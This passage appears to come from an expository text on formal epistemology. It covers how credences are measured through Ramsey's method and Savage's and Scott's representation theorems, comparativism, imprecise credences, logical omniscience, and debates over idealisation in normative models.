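c(P) = (des(dinner) − des(socks)) / (des(festival) − des(socks)) = (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.75.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale makes no difference. If we had given the socks 20 and the festival 100, the dinner would have had 80, which is still 0.75 of the way from the socks to the festival.

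Ramsey had to assume that the method would also give the same credence with different prizes. If we replace the festival ticket with the concert ticket, the gamble should be worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, halfway between the cinema and the concert. If Sydney values it at only 0.30, this gamble gives a credence of 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.60 instead of 0.75, so Sydney has no single credence in P to measure.

Sydney values a festival ticket more if there is beer in the fridge. Ramsey dealt with this by letting the outcomes of gambles be complete courses of the world, which already include whether there is beer. Elliott has a similar restriction. Bradley points out the further difficulty that no proposition is neutral in every respect. If Sydney holds the gamble "festival if heads, socks if tails", Sydney cares very much about heads. Bradley therefore requires only that heads makes no difference to how much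 Sydney wants plain outcomes, as opposed to gambles.

None of the four steps makes Sydney's credences obey the probability axioms. The credences in P and in not-P have to add up to 1, but otherwise we measure each proposition more or less separately. Amos Barshad could have a higher credence that the Wu-Tang album would come out and be incredible than that it would come out at all. To prove that credences are additive, Ramsey needed another assumption, that for every level of desirability there is a course of the world at that level in which P is true and one in which P is false. Bradley argues that this is inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework and replaces it with the assumption that for any P and Q, some way for P to be true would be exactly as desirable as Q. Elliott thinks it is an advantage that the method allows incoherent credences. This seems right, because we can't use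 a method that guarantees that someone's credences obey the axioms to test whether they do.

### What Savage proved

The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known representation theorem in 1954. He treated an act as an assignment of an outcome to each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for instance, leaves you dry but burdened if it rains and merely burdened if it doesn't. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, set out the general form that theorems of this kind share. Suppose a person's preferences among acts meet certain conditions. Then there are a probability function p and a utility function u, which assigns numbers to outcomes, such that the person prefers act f to act g exactly when

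Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) > Σ p(s) × u(g(s)),

where each sum runs over all the states s. In other words, the person's preferences are those of someone who maximises expected utility.

Some of the conditions look like requirements of rationality. Preferences must be transitive, and if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the preference between them must depend only on the other states. Others require a very large supply of acts so that the numbers can be fixed precisely.

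The theorem establishes that p and u exist, that p is unique, and that u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale. But p is unique only among *probability functions* that combine with utility by the *expected utility rule*. The proof does not rule out other kinds of function that combine with utility in some other way.

This matters for a popular argument for probabilism. Its premises are that rational people's preferences meet Savage's conditions and that anyone whose preferences meet them has credences given by p. Since p obeys the axioms, it would follow that rational people's credences do too.

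### Zynda's rival numbers

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences like these also fit credences that break the axioms. Take the p that Savage's theorem provides and define

b = 9p + 1.

On this scale, certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1. If p assigns 0.5 each to heads and tails, b assigns them 5.5 each. Those add up to 11, but b assigns 10 to "heads or tails", so b is not additive.

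To keep the person's preferences the same, we have to change the decision rule. Since p = (b − 1)/9, we can rank each act by Σ (b(s) − 1) × u(f(s)), which is nine times the act's expected utility. Suppose p(P) is 0.7, so that b(P) is 7.3 and b(not-P) is 3.7. The person can choose between a gamble worth 10 if P and 0 if not, and an outcome worth 6.8 for certain.

| Numbers and rule | Gamble | Certain outcome | Preferred |
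|---|---|---|---|
| p with expected utility | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 6.8 | Gamble |
| b with the altered rule | 6.3 × 10 + 2.7 × 0 = 63 | (6.3 + 2.7) × 6.8 = 61.2 | Gamble |
| b with the old rule | 7.3 × 10 + 3.7 × 0 = 73 | (7.3 + 3.7) × 6.8 = 74.8 | Certain outcome |

The first two rows agree and would do so for every choice, so no preference could show that the person's credences are p rather than b. Zynda concludes that the argument for probabilism needs some addition to work. Its defenders could give up the idea that there is a fact about which numbers are correct, say that only non-numerical features of credence are real, or find other grounds, such as simplicity, for taking p to be the true description.

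### Having credences and acting as if one had them

Meacham and Weisberg think the difficulty would remain even if nobody had thought of b. A cash machine can be represented as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan will endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her endangered, yet he prefers a plan that will keep her safe. Savage's theorem still assigns him the credences he had before the blow, although he no longer has them.

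Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem doesn't rule out Holmes's condition. To call it impossible, one must also assume that credences and utilities can't be so disconnected from preferences. If that assumption is an empirical claim about people, they think it is false or unsupported. Some people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer, and psychologists have found many other departures from expected utility. If instead we *define* credences as the numbers that the theorem provides, then people whose preferences break the theorem's conditions have no credences, and everyone else obeys the axioms by definition, so probabilism would be a norm that nobody could violate.

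David Christensen tried to repair the argument with the norm that if you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer staking a prize on B. He hoped that only probabilistic credences would satisfy this norm for someone whose preferences met Savage's conditions. But any function that puts propositions in the same order as p will satisfy it, such as Meacham and Weisberg's 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 8.

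Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek reached a similar verdict in 2007 about attempts to define credence by preferences or bets. They imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes and therefore between all gambles. Ramsey's method doesn't work on the monk, because it requires at least one prize that the person prefers to another. Yet the monk may be more confident of rain than of snow. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat credence as a primitive concept, understood through its place in our best theory of rational belief and decision rather than through a definition. This view, called *primitivism* about credence, explains how the monk can have credences, but it doesn't yet explain why one number describes them better than another.

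Interpretivists such as Patrick Maher hold instead that attributing credences and utilities to someone is correct if it makes good enough sense of their preferences, and better sense than any rival attribution. This narrows the gap between being representable as having certain credences and having them. Maher could try to set b aside because p makes simpler sense of the same choices. Holmes's case is harder for him, because if only preferences count, he has to say that the blow didn't change Holmes's credences. An interpretivist who also counted what Holmes says and fears could agree that they changed, but would have to interpret much more than the preferences in Savage's theorem.

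Elliott replies that critics have mistaken the purpose of the theorems. Momentum depends on mass and velocity, and under suitable conditions we can assign numbers to all three together, but nobody concludes from this that mass is just a pattern in momentum. Likewise, we can use preferences to explain what credence numbers mean without claiming that credences consist of preferences. Ramsey described a belief's degree as a causal property, the extent to which we are prepared to act on the belief. The monk's state can have this property even though it has no effects in someone who wants nothing.

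Elliott also thinks Zynda's example shows less than it seems to. Force equals mass times acceleration if we use newtons, kilograms and metres per second squared. If we measure mass in pounds instead, the formula needs a conversion factor, but this doesn't give us a rival theory of mass. Likewise, p and b each describe a person's confidence correctly when used with their own rule. If we counted as real only what every such representation had in common, even the order of the numbers wouldn't count. For example, we could replace each p with a degree of doubt, d = 1 − p, and rank acts by Σ (1 − d(s)) × u(f(s)). More confidence would then mean a lower number, but the preferences would be the same.

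This answers Zynda's example well, but not the Holmes example. The functions p and b may be two notations for one state of mind, but Holmes's old and new credences are different states. Elliott treats the theory that people act on their credences and utilities as part of the background to the measurement. Where the theory is badly wrong about someone, as it is about Holmes, the numbers will be wrong too, just as bathroom scales are wrong in an accelerating lift. The theory may also need changing for everyone. If people weight outcomes by their attitude to risk as well as by their confidence, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, Ramsey-style methods measure the combined weight. Separating out the credence then requires further conditions on preference.

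Elliott accepts that no theorem of this kind shows that people really have the credences it assigns to them. So the theorems can help explain what credence numbers mean, but Meacham and Weisberg are right that they don't by themselves justify probabilism.

### Starting from "more confident than"

*Comparativism* is the view that comparisons of confidence are more basic than numerical credences. It is attractive because most people can say whether they are more confident of rain than of snow, but few can say by how much. Stefánsson (2016) holds that comparative beliefs, unlike numerical ones, are psychologically real, and that probabilism is fundamentally a set of constraints on comparisons. Bowen (2023), in *Comparative Beliefs and Imprecise Credences*, also takes comparisons to be primitive and uses them to explain numerical degrees of belief. Bowen adds that it is natural to describe someone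 as simply lacking a comparison. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* gives the example of a person who has no view on whether copper passing one price in 2025 is more likely than nickel passing another. A single credence function can't represent this, because it assigns a number to each proposition and any two numbers can be compared.

If comparisons are basic, which rankings can a probability function represent? Write A ≽ B for "the person is at least as confident of A as of B". De Finetti proposed five conditions:

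- A proposition true in every possibility ranks above one true in none.
- Nothing ranks below a proposition true in no possibility.
- If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- If C is incompatible with both A and B, then A ≽ B exactly when (A or C) ≽ (B or C).

The last condition is a version of additivity without numbers. If you think Alice is at least as likely to win as Bob, you should think that Alice or Carol is at least as likely to win as Bob or Carol. Every ranking that agrees with a probability function meets all five conditions. De Finetti conjectured the converse, that any ranking meeting the conditions agrees with some probability function.

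Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted this in 1959. Imagine a race between five horses, exactly one of which will win, and write {1,3} for the proposition that the winner is horse 1 or horse 3. Someone ranks the following propositions, where ≺ means "ranks below":

- {4} ≺ {1,3}
- {2,3} ≺ {1,4}
- {1,5} ≺ {3,4}
- {1,3,4} ≺ {2,5}

Suppose that a probability function agreed with this ranking, and let p₁ be the probability that horse 1 wins, and so on. Each line would then be an inequality between sums. For example, the first would be p₄ < p₁ + p₃. Adding up the left-hand sides of all four gives

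p₄ + (p₂ + p₃) + (p₁ + p₅) + (p₁ + p₃ + p₄) = 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅.

Adding up the right-hand sides gives

(p₁ + p₃) + (p₁ + p₄) + (p₃ + p₄) + (p₂ + p₅) = 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅.

The first total would have to be smaller than the second, but they are the same. So no probability function fits.

We still have to check that a complete ranking with these four comparisons can meet de Finetti's conditions. We can give horses 1 to 5 weights of 1.1, 2, 3.1, 4.1 and 6, and rank every set of horses by its total weight. This ranking meets the conditions and has the first three comparisons, but it reverses the fourth, because {1,3,4} weighs 8.3 and {2,5} weighs 8. No other set weighs between 8 and 8.3, so we can swap these two without breaking transitivity. The swap also preserves the last condition, because the two sets share no horses and together include all five, so no horse can be added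 to both or removed from both.

A stronger condition fixes this problem, and Dana Scott stated it in a simple form in 1964. Take two lists of propositions of the same length, and suppose that in every possibility the lists contain the same number of truths. Under Scott's condition, you cannot be at least as confident of each proposition on one list as of its partner on the other, and more confident of at least one. The four comparisons violate this condition. Two propositions on each side are true if horse 1 wins, one on each side is true if horse 2 wins, and the numbers also match for the other three horses. Scott proved that when there are finitely many propositions, a ranking that meets de Finetti's first, second and fourth conditions agrees with a probability function exactly when it also meets Scott's.

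Scott's condition may be a requirement of rationality, or it may only be needed for the mathematics. Suppose there is a ticket for each of the eight propositions that pays $1 if the proposition is true. The person would prefer each ticket on the right to its partner on the left, although the four on the right are certain to pay the same total as the four on the left. That looks like a mistake, which suggests the condition is a requirement of rationality. But few people would have thought of it by reflecting on what "more confident than" means, and de Finetti had conjectured that his weaker conditions were enough.

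### How much a ranking leaves out

Scott's theorem guarantees at least one probability function, but there may be many. Suppose someone is more confident of P than of not-P and has no opinions about anything else, apart from certainties. Any probability for P above 0.5 and below 1 fits their ranking. In an example of Elliott's, this person chooses between a bet that pays $1 if P is true and a bet that pays $2 if P is false. If c(P) is 0.6, the bets are worth $0.60 and $0.80 on average, so the second is better. If c(P) is 0.8, they are worth $0.80 and $0.40, so the first is better. The person's confidence ranking is the same in both cases, but expected utility theory recommends different choices.

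A complete ranking of propositions by credence can also fail to settle whether one is evidence for another. Elliott compares two credence functions over four possibilities. One assigns them 0.02, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.72, and the other 0.03, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.71. Both rank all sixteen propositions in the same order. Suppose the person learns that either the second or the fourth possibility is actual. On the first function, their credence that either the third or the fourth is actual stays at 0.90, because 0.72/0.80 is 0.90. On the second, it rises from 0.89 to about 0.899, so what they learned is evidence for that proposition only on the second function.

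Comparativists can reply that real people have opinions about many more things. Suppose the person also compares P with the results of three tosses of a fair coin, and regards all eight sequences of heads and tails as equally likely. If P ranks above any six of the sequences together but below any seven, its probability is between 0.75 and 0.875. More tosses would narrow the range further. This brings back numbers, but only for people who make enough comparisons. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) defends this result. It favours the view that comparative confidence is real and that we construct numerical probability from it. On this view, people may have comparative confidence even if they don't meet the conditions for measuring it.

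Meacham and Weisberg doubt that a ranking is enough to explain how people think. You would immediately choose to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one might take longer, presumably because the difference in confidence is much smaller. They also object that if only the order is real, it makes no sense to say that one person is more confident of something than another. Stefánsson has offered a comparativist account of such claims. Elliott argues that it fails and that we should think of confidence as a quantity without units, like a ratio, which would let us compare people directly. Ramsey's method produces such a quantity because it divides one gap in desirability by another.

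Scott's conditions, like de Finetti's, also exclude anyone who is more confident of a proposition than of something it entails, as Barshad was if he meant what he said. In that case, the theorem gives him no credences about the album or anything else. *'Ramseyfying' Probabilistic Comparativism* (Elliott 2020) develops a version of comparativism with weaker conditions, but Elliott's later work suggests that such versions still require a good deal of logical consistency. This is a serious drawback if we want to describe people and not only ideally rational agents.

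Konek also keeps comparisons at the centre, but his approach is less like measurement. He treats credences as estimates of truth values, where a truth counts as 1 and a falsehood as 0. Your credences are whichever estimates make the best sense of your comparisons. Suppose Grandma judges from her bones and the behaviour of the cows that rain is more likely than not. A weather app then shows a probability of rain above 50%, which supports her judgement. For Konek, such estimates could make sense of her opinions even if no app or forecaster had ever produced them. This is interpretivism based on comparisons instead of preferences, so the monk's indifference to every outcome would not prevent him from having credences.

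### Telling real features from conventions of scale

To tell when a feature of the numbers reflects something about a person's confidence, Elliott adapts a test from the theory of measurement. Temperature illustrates the test. The highest temperature recorded in Australia is 50.7°C and the highest in Antarctica is 19.8°C. The first is more than double the second in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where they are about 123 and 68, so "more than double" is an artefact of the scale. On both scales, however, the Australian record is just over halfway between water's freezing and boiling points, so that is a fact about temperature.

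To apply the test to credence, we first specify which relations among mental states the numbers represent and how they represent them, including any rule for combining credence with utility. We then consider every assignment of numbers that represents those relations in that way. Any feature that differs between these assignments is a convention, which leaves the features they all share as candidates for being real.

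| Feature | Ramsey's method with the expected utility rule | Ranking alone |
|---|---|---|
| P has a higher number than Q | Same in every assignment | Same in every assignment |
| P has twice the number of Q | Same in every assignment | Can vary, unless the ranking is rich enough |
| Certainty is 1 and not 10 | Same, but only because we chose this rule | Convention |

The second step is necessary because almost nothing would pass the test without it. Even "twice as long" depends on our decision to represent laying rods end to end by addition. If we represented it by multiplication, we could give a one-metre rod the number 2, a two-metre rod 4 and a four-metre rod 16. The four-metre rod's number would then be the square of the two-metre rod's, not double it, though the rods would be the same. For the same reason, b's failure to be additive does not show irrationality. Under Zynda's rule, the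 counterpart of additivity for incompatible A and B is b(A or B) = b(A) + b(B) − 1, and b satisfies it.

The first step needs more than mathematics, because Elliott requires the relations to be natural ones. Otherwise we could pick a credence function, define a relation that holds between two propositions whenever the function's number for one is double its number for the other, and declare that doubling is real. On Ramsey's account, being twice as confident of P as of Q consists in the chance to win the festival ticket if P is true improving on the socks by twice as much as the same chance if Q is true. Anyone who thinks this leaves out what confidence is, because the monk could be twice as confident too, has to find another relation that the monk's states stand in and that gives "twice" a meaning.

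## Choosing idealisations and checking what depends on them

Ramsey's method needs a person who can compare gambles over complete courses of the world, and Savage's theorem covers only people who have a preference between any two acts. Nobody meets either condition. These idealisations may still be acceptable, since physicists learn a great deal from frictionless planes, but physicists know roughly which results friction would change. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, argues that philosophers who use credence functions need to do much more to check which of their results depend on their idealisations.

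### Distorting, leaving out and perfecting

Roussos takes two kinds of idealisation from the philosophy of science. A *Galilean* idealisation distorts a property, as when a physicist sets friction to zero. An *Aristotelian* idealisation leaves a property out, as when an ecologist predicts the number of fish in a pond and ignores their sizes. Exact, complete credences are Galilean, because people's actual opinions are imprecise and incomplete. Decision theory's restriction to belief and desire is Aristotelian, because it leaves out the rest of a person's psychology. When a model omits a property, we can ask whether adding it would change the result. A distortion is more dangerous, because it puts a false statement into the model from which other results may follow.

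"Ideal" can also mean perfectly rational rather than simplified. Sydney's table of possibilities left out the brand of beer, but nobody thinks a perfectly rational person would ignore brands. Roussos (2024) warns in a book review, *Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology*, that people on opposite sides of this distinction tend to talk past each other. For instance, pointing out that all models simplify doesn't help someone who wants to study failures of logic. The same assumption can be an idealisation of either sort. Many economists assume that preferences are transitive because this is close enough to the truth, while many philosophers assume it because they think preferences ought to be transitive.

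### Exact numbers, complete opinions and instant updating

Ramsey's method gave Sydney a credence of exactly 0.75 that the next passer-by would be wearing a hat. The usual way to relax this exactness is to represent a person by a set of credence functions instead of one. Suppose you know that one coin is fair, and all you know about another is that someone has bent it. Every function in your set gives the fair coin a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, but their values for the bent coin range from, say, 0.1 to 0.9. A single function might well give both coins 0.5, which would hide the difference in your evidence. You count as more confident of A than of B if every function in the set gives A the higher number. When you learn something, you conditionalize each function separately.

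This has some odd results. Suppose a friend tosses both coins and tells you only that they landed the same way up. Take a function on which the bent coin has probability b of landing heads and the tosses are independent. The new probability that the fair coin landed heads is

0.5b / (0.5b + 0.5(1 − b)) = b.

Learning something can widen your credence in heads on a fair coin from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.1 to 0.9, even if you have forgotten nothing. Philosophers call this *dilation* and disagree about whether it is a fault.

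In 2010 Adam Elga raised a problem about how to act on a set of credence functions. Suppose one bet loses you $10 if the bent coin lands heads and wins you $15 if it lands tails, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees you $5. But if b, your credence in heads, is 0.9, the first bet has an expected value of −$7.50, and if b is 0.1, so does the second. If you are offered the bets in turn and accept only those with positive expected value on every function in your set, you will refuse both. Elga concluded that rational credences must be exact. Others have looked for a better decision rule. It is also hard to say why the lowest value of b in the set should be 0.1 rather than 0.11, so some of the false precision remains.

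The standard model also gives everyone an opinion on everything. We can relax this by leaving gaps in the credence function, or by using a set of credence functions that differ, which would suit the person with no view about copper and nickel prices. The norms then need rewording. Suppose someone is more confident of A than of B, and of B than of C, but has never compared A with C. Under transitivity as de Finetti stated it, this is a mistake. Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce proposed instead that a person's opinions should be *coherently extendible*, meaning that the gaps can be filled without breaking the rules. The person who never compared A with C meets this standard, but someone who made the four comparisons about the horse race does not, because no probability function fits those comparisons.

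Another idealisation is that updating takes no time or effort, so Sydney adjusts every relevant credence immediately on reading the flatmate's message. *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (Thorstad 2023) describes two ways to relax this. One, from Abelard Podgorski, asks how it is rational to deliberate about new evidence and allows as much delay as that deliberation takes. The other supposes that people consult a few samples from memory instead of everything they know. Suppose your evidence makes it 70% likely that a distant tree is a pine and 30% likely that it is a birch. If you go by a single sample, you will say "pine" only 70% of the time, and you can expect to be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Always saying "pine" would raise this to 70%. Thorstad thinks settling for one sample can still be rational when time is short.

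### A credence of 0.7 in a theorem

Logical omniscience is the hardest idealisation to relax. Lagrange proved in 1770 that every natural number is the sum of four squares (counting 0 as a square). Suppose Ines has never seen the proof but has tried a few dozen numbers, such as 23 = 9 + 9 + 4 + 1, and her credence in the theorem is 0.7.

Ines's credence of 0.7 in the theorem breaks the axiom of normality, because the theorem is true in every possibility. She will probably break additivity too, even though her credence that the theorem is false is 0.3, and 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The theorem cannot be false, so "the theorem is false" and "this fair coin will land heads" cannot both be true. By additivity, her credence that at least one of them is true should be 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. But Ines thinks that they might both be true, so she will subtract 0.15 for the overlap and say 0.65. The standard model can't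 even represent her credences of 0.7 in the theorem and 1 in "it will rain or it won't", because it treats the two as one proposition, which can have only one credence.

Suppose Ines will buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true. A bookmaker who knows the proof buys one. Ines receives 70 cents and must pay $1, so she loses 30 cents whatever happens. Ramsey and de Finetti pointed out that anyone whose betting prices break the probability axioms can be made to take a sure loss like this, and many philosophers take this as a sign of irrationality.

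In some cases that seems right. Suppose Amos Barshad's credence that the Wu-Tang album would come out was 0.6, and his credence that it would come out and be incredible was 0.7. A bookmaker could sell him a $1 ticket on the second for 70 cents and buy a $1 ticket on the first from him for 60 cents. Barshad could work out in a minute that he would be 10 cents down and could never win it back, because whenever his ticket paid out he would owe the bookmaker $1.

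Ines can't work out that she will lose, because she lacks the bookmaker's proof. She is more like someone who bets on a race against a person who has already seen the result. Her loss is certain given the facts, but we would call her badly informed, not irrational. Leonhard Euler worked on this theorem for decades without proving it, and it would be strange to call him irrational for that.

Ines would not do better by making herself certain, either. Suppose she meets ten conjectures that she can't tell apart, and seven of them are theorems. We can score each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0. If she gives every conjecture 0.7, her average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she gives every conjecture 1, it is 0.30, which is worse. She would score 0 by giving the theorems 1 and the rest 0, but she can't follow that advice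 because she can't tell which conjectures are theorems.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, makes the same point using the claim that the trillionth digit of π is 2. A credence of 1/10 seems perfectly rational, but probabilism allows only 0 or 1. Dogramaci attributes this conflict to confusing having support for an attitude with holding it rationally. Ines accepts the axioms of arithmetic, which entail the theorem giving the digit, so in one sense she has support for certainty. But if she leapt from the axioms to the theorem without intermediate steps, her certainty would not be rational. For Dogramaci, a credence is rational when the person reached it by good rules of reasoning, and these rules permit people to draw conclusions without requiring them to draw them all.

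### Models of people who are unsure of logic

Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that we replace "true in every possibility" with "true in every possibility that this person hasn't ruled out". Ines can then have a credence of 0.7 in the theorem. Hacking also allowed that a person can know p, and know that q is true if p is, without knowing q, because they haven't drawn the inference. This is realistic, but it makes a person's other opinions harder to predict.

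In the 1980s Daniel Garber kept more of the standard model. He added sentences of the form "A entails B" and treated them as having no internal structure, so that someone could be unsure of them. He gave them some of their meaning by requiring the credence in "A, and A entails B" to equal the credence in "A and B, and A entails B". Ines can be unsure whether the axioms entail the theorem, but if she is certain of the axioms and becomes certain that they entail the theorem, she must be certain of the theorem. People in Garber's model are still omniscient about the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

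A third option is to add impossible cases to the set of possibilities, including some in which Lagrange's theorem is false. The axioms then hold over the larger set. But we have to decide which impossible cases to include. If we include those where "the album will come out and be incredible" is true and "the album will come out" is false, Barshad no longer counts as making a mistake under the model.

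In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a different test. They treat credences in mathematical sentences as prices that change from day to day. The prices pass the test if no trader using an efficient method of calculation can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They found an algorithm that passes, and showed that its credences obey the axioms in the limit. If no such trader can find a pattern in the digits of π, the algorithm's credence that a far-off digit is 2 will approach 1/10, as Dogramaci would like. This is a more reasonable standard for Ines than avoiding every sure loss, since one bookmaker with one proof does not make her fail it. But the standard concerns the long run, so it gives her little guidance on what her credence should be today, and the algorithm is far too slow for anyone to use.

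### Modelling or bad theory

Most philosophers who reject logical omniscience still use the standard model, and Roussos asks what could justify this. If they are proposing a theory of rational credence and mean every consequence of it literally, they have to say whether each assumption is a norm. If all of them are norms, mathematicians were irrational to have any doubt about Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. If some are not norms, the theory contains falsehoods about us, and its defenders have no method for separating the results we should believe from those we should ignore. Scientists who build models do have such methods, so Roussos concludes that the choice is "modelling or bust".

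One such method is to supply what Roman Frigg and James Nguyen call a *key*. A map's key explains that a blue line stands for a river, so that readers don't take the colour to be the river's own. A key for a credence model would specify which features describe real people, which are demands on them, and which are artefacts. Suppose a philosopher thinks that people who know that one claim entails another should be at least as confident in the second as in the first. The standard model cannot represent which entailments someone knows, so the philosopher pretends that people know them all. Certainty in every theorem is then an artefact, and the key should mark it as one so that readers don't use the model to study mathematical reasoning. The uniqueness of p in Savage's theorem needs a similar note, since Zynda's b, combined with its own rule, would represent the same preferences equally well.

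Roussos argues that a theorist who restricts the theory to people with complete opinions has started modelling, and so has one who leaves logical omniscience for colleagues to deal with, because both now need to keep track of what the restriction or the postponed work affects. He also admits that modelling has drawbacks. A proof of probabilism that relies on complete opinions no longer establishes a norm for everyone, and a philosopher can only conjecture that the norm holds more widely. Each model serves a limited purpose, so we may end up with several that conflict and none that covers everything. A counterexample counts directly against a model only if it falls within the model's scope, so modellers have to state the scope in advance. Otherwise they could dismiss any awkward case as outside it.

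The dilemma leaves out the possibility of a better theory. Dogramaci's rules of reasoning are meant literally and do not require omniscience. But he has stated only a few so far, so anyone who wants to use the existing theorems still needs Roussos's advice.

Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, holds that many supposed norms of rationality are only conveniences, like the assumption in fluid mechanics that liquids can't be compressed. This is plausible for the requirements to have exact credences and to have an opinion about everything, since it is hard to see why having no view on the price of nickel would be irrational. Colyvan's view is less plausible for the rule that Barshad broke, because people who notice that they have broken it usually want to change their minds.

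Daniel Greco's *Idealization in Epistemology* (2023) goes further than Roussos in giving up on a single account. Greco recommends being a "modest modeller", who uses a patchwork of partial models and judgement to choose between them. He also warns that removing one idealisation can introduce a similar one. For example, theorists adopted Jeffrey's updating rule to avoid certainty about evidence, but Greco argues that the rule makes some of what a person learns immune to later doubts about its source, which is also a kind of certainty.

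Greco applies this modesty to David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, that the nearby railway ran north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Most philosophers who discuss the case say that Lewis's beliefs were in separate fragments. Greco says that we should model Lewis as having one consistent set of beliefs, and choose the set according to what we want to explain. Thorstad, in *Idealization in epistemology*, a review of the book, objects that if there is a fact about what Lewis believed, we should hope for something better than two descriptions that contradict each other. This objection seems right, and it raises a problem for keys, which separate what is true of Lewis from what is true only in the model. If what Lewis believes depends on the modeller's purposes, it is hard to see what would make a key wrong.

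### Ideals for limited thinkers

Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, defends the view that demands like logical omniscience are genuine norms that apply to us, which Roussos thinks is hopeless. Carr compares these demands to library rules. Kerry ought to return her books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5.40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because only the second takes it as settled that she will be late. Similarly, Carr could say that Ines ought to be certain of the theorem, but that given that she can't prove it, she ought to have a credence of about 0.7.

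Carr's reply to the charge that we can't be bound by rules we can't follow is a good one, but it doesn't establish which rules belong at the top of the list. Dogramaci doubts that knowing the digits of π has anything to do with even perfect rationality, and suggests that it takes speed and memory instead. Carr's reply also gives no reason to think that an ideal thinker would have exact credences, and she allows that ideal epistemologists disagree about that.

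Carr argues for studying ideal norms on the grounds that only they are "normatively robust", meaning that they do not depend on convention or context. When we judge real people, we excuse poor memory and slow calculation but not bias or wishful thinking, and Carr finds no principled place to draw the line. Thorstad proposes drawing it by holding fixed a person's cognitive architecture, meaning the features of the mind that stay constant over time and across tasks, such as working memory capacity. Ines's limited memory then excuses her, but an inflated opinion of her own driving would not, because her architecture allows her to reason her way to a better opinion. Thorstad admits that the line may not be perfectly sharp, but we still distinguish culpable from innocent ignorance even though that line is not perfectly sharp either.

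A separate objection is that ideals make bad advice. Karlan argues in *On non-ideal individual epistemology* that someone who tries to follow the ideal rules may get no answer at all, where a rough method would have given a fairly reliable one. Daoust (2024) argues in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* that even getting closer to the ideal can do harm. Suppose Ines raises her credence in the theorem from 0.7 to 0.9 but forgets to lower her credence of 0.3 that it is false. Her credences are now closer to the ideal of 1 and 0, but she will pay $1.20 for a pair of tickets that are certain to return $1 in total. A bookmaker can now exploit her without knowing any number theory. Carr agrees that getting closer to the ideal isn't always an improvement, so the objection applies only to people who use the ideal as a target.

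*Robustness* has another meaning in the sciences, where a result is robust if it survives changes in the assumptions behind it. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) replies to Carr that anyone who wants robust norms has to confirm that the central results of idealised epistemology also hold in other contexts. This identifies a gap in Carr's case, since a norm might not depend on convention and still hold only for thinkers with unlimited powers. The reply doesn't contradict her, though, if the two are using the word differently.

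### Checking what a conclusion depends on

Roussos gives an example of a result that did not hold once an idealisation was relaxed. When a group votes on three options, a majority may prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and another C to A. William Gehrlein found in 1983 that such cycles become more likely as the group grows, which made some people worry that democracy was irrational. Yet cycles seem to be rare in practice. Gehrlein had assumed that every ranking was equally common among voters, an exact balance that no real electorate has. Christian List later proved that with suitable departures from this assumption, however slight, the chance of a cycle shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

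The same kind of check works on the theorem about Bob, who is certain that Q is true if P is, and is twice as confident of P as of its negation. To prove that his credence that Q is false is at most 1/3, we divide the cases where Q is false into those where P is true and those where P is false. Bob gives no credence to the first group and at most 1/3 to the second, because his total credence that P is false is 1/3.

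We first list the model's assumptions and mark the ones the proof uses. Then we weaken them one at a time.

| Assumption | Does the proof use it? | Weaker version | What happens to the limit of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | Yes | A set of functions that give P between 0.60 and 0.70 | It rises to 0.40 |
| An opinion on everything | Yes | Bob has no opinion about Q | It applies to any opinion he forms, if he keeps his others |
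| Logical omniscience | Yes, though no step mentions it | Bob hasn't seen that if Q is false, P is false | It disappears |
| Costless updating | No | Bob takes time to update | It stays the same |
| Additivity | Yes | Credences in P and its negation may add up to less than 1 | It stays the same |

Logical omniscience is easy to miss because it enters before the proof begins, when we treat propositions as sets of possibilities. The row on additivity shows that a proof can rely on a stronger assumption than it needs. In Dempster–Shafer theory, which measures how far evidence supports a claim, the numbers for P and its negation can add up to less than 1. If the number for P is twice the number for its negation, the number for the negation is still at most 1/3. If Bob is also certain that Q is true if P is, the number for Q being false is at most 1/3 too.

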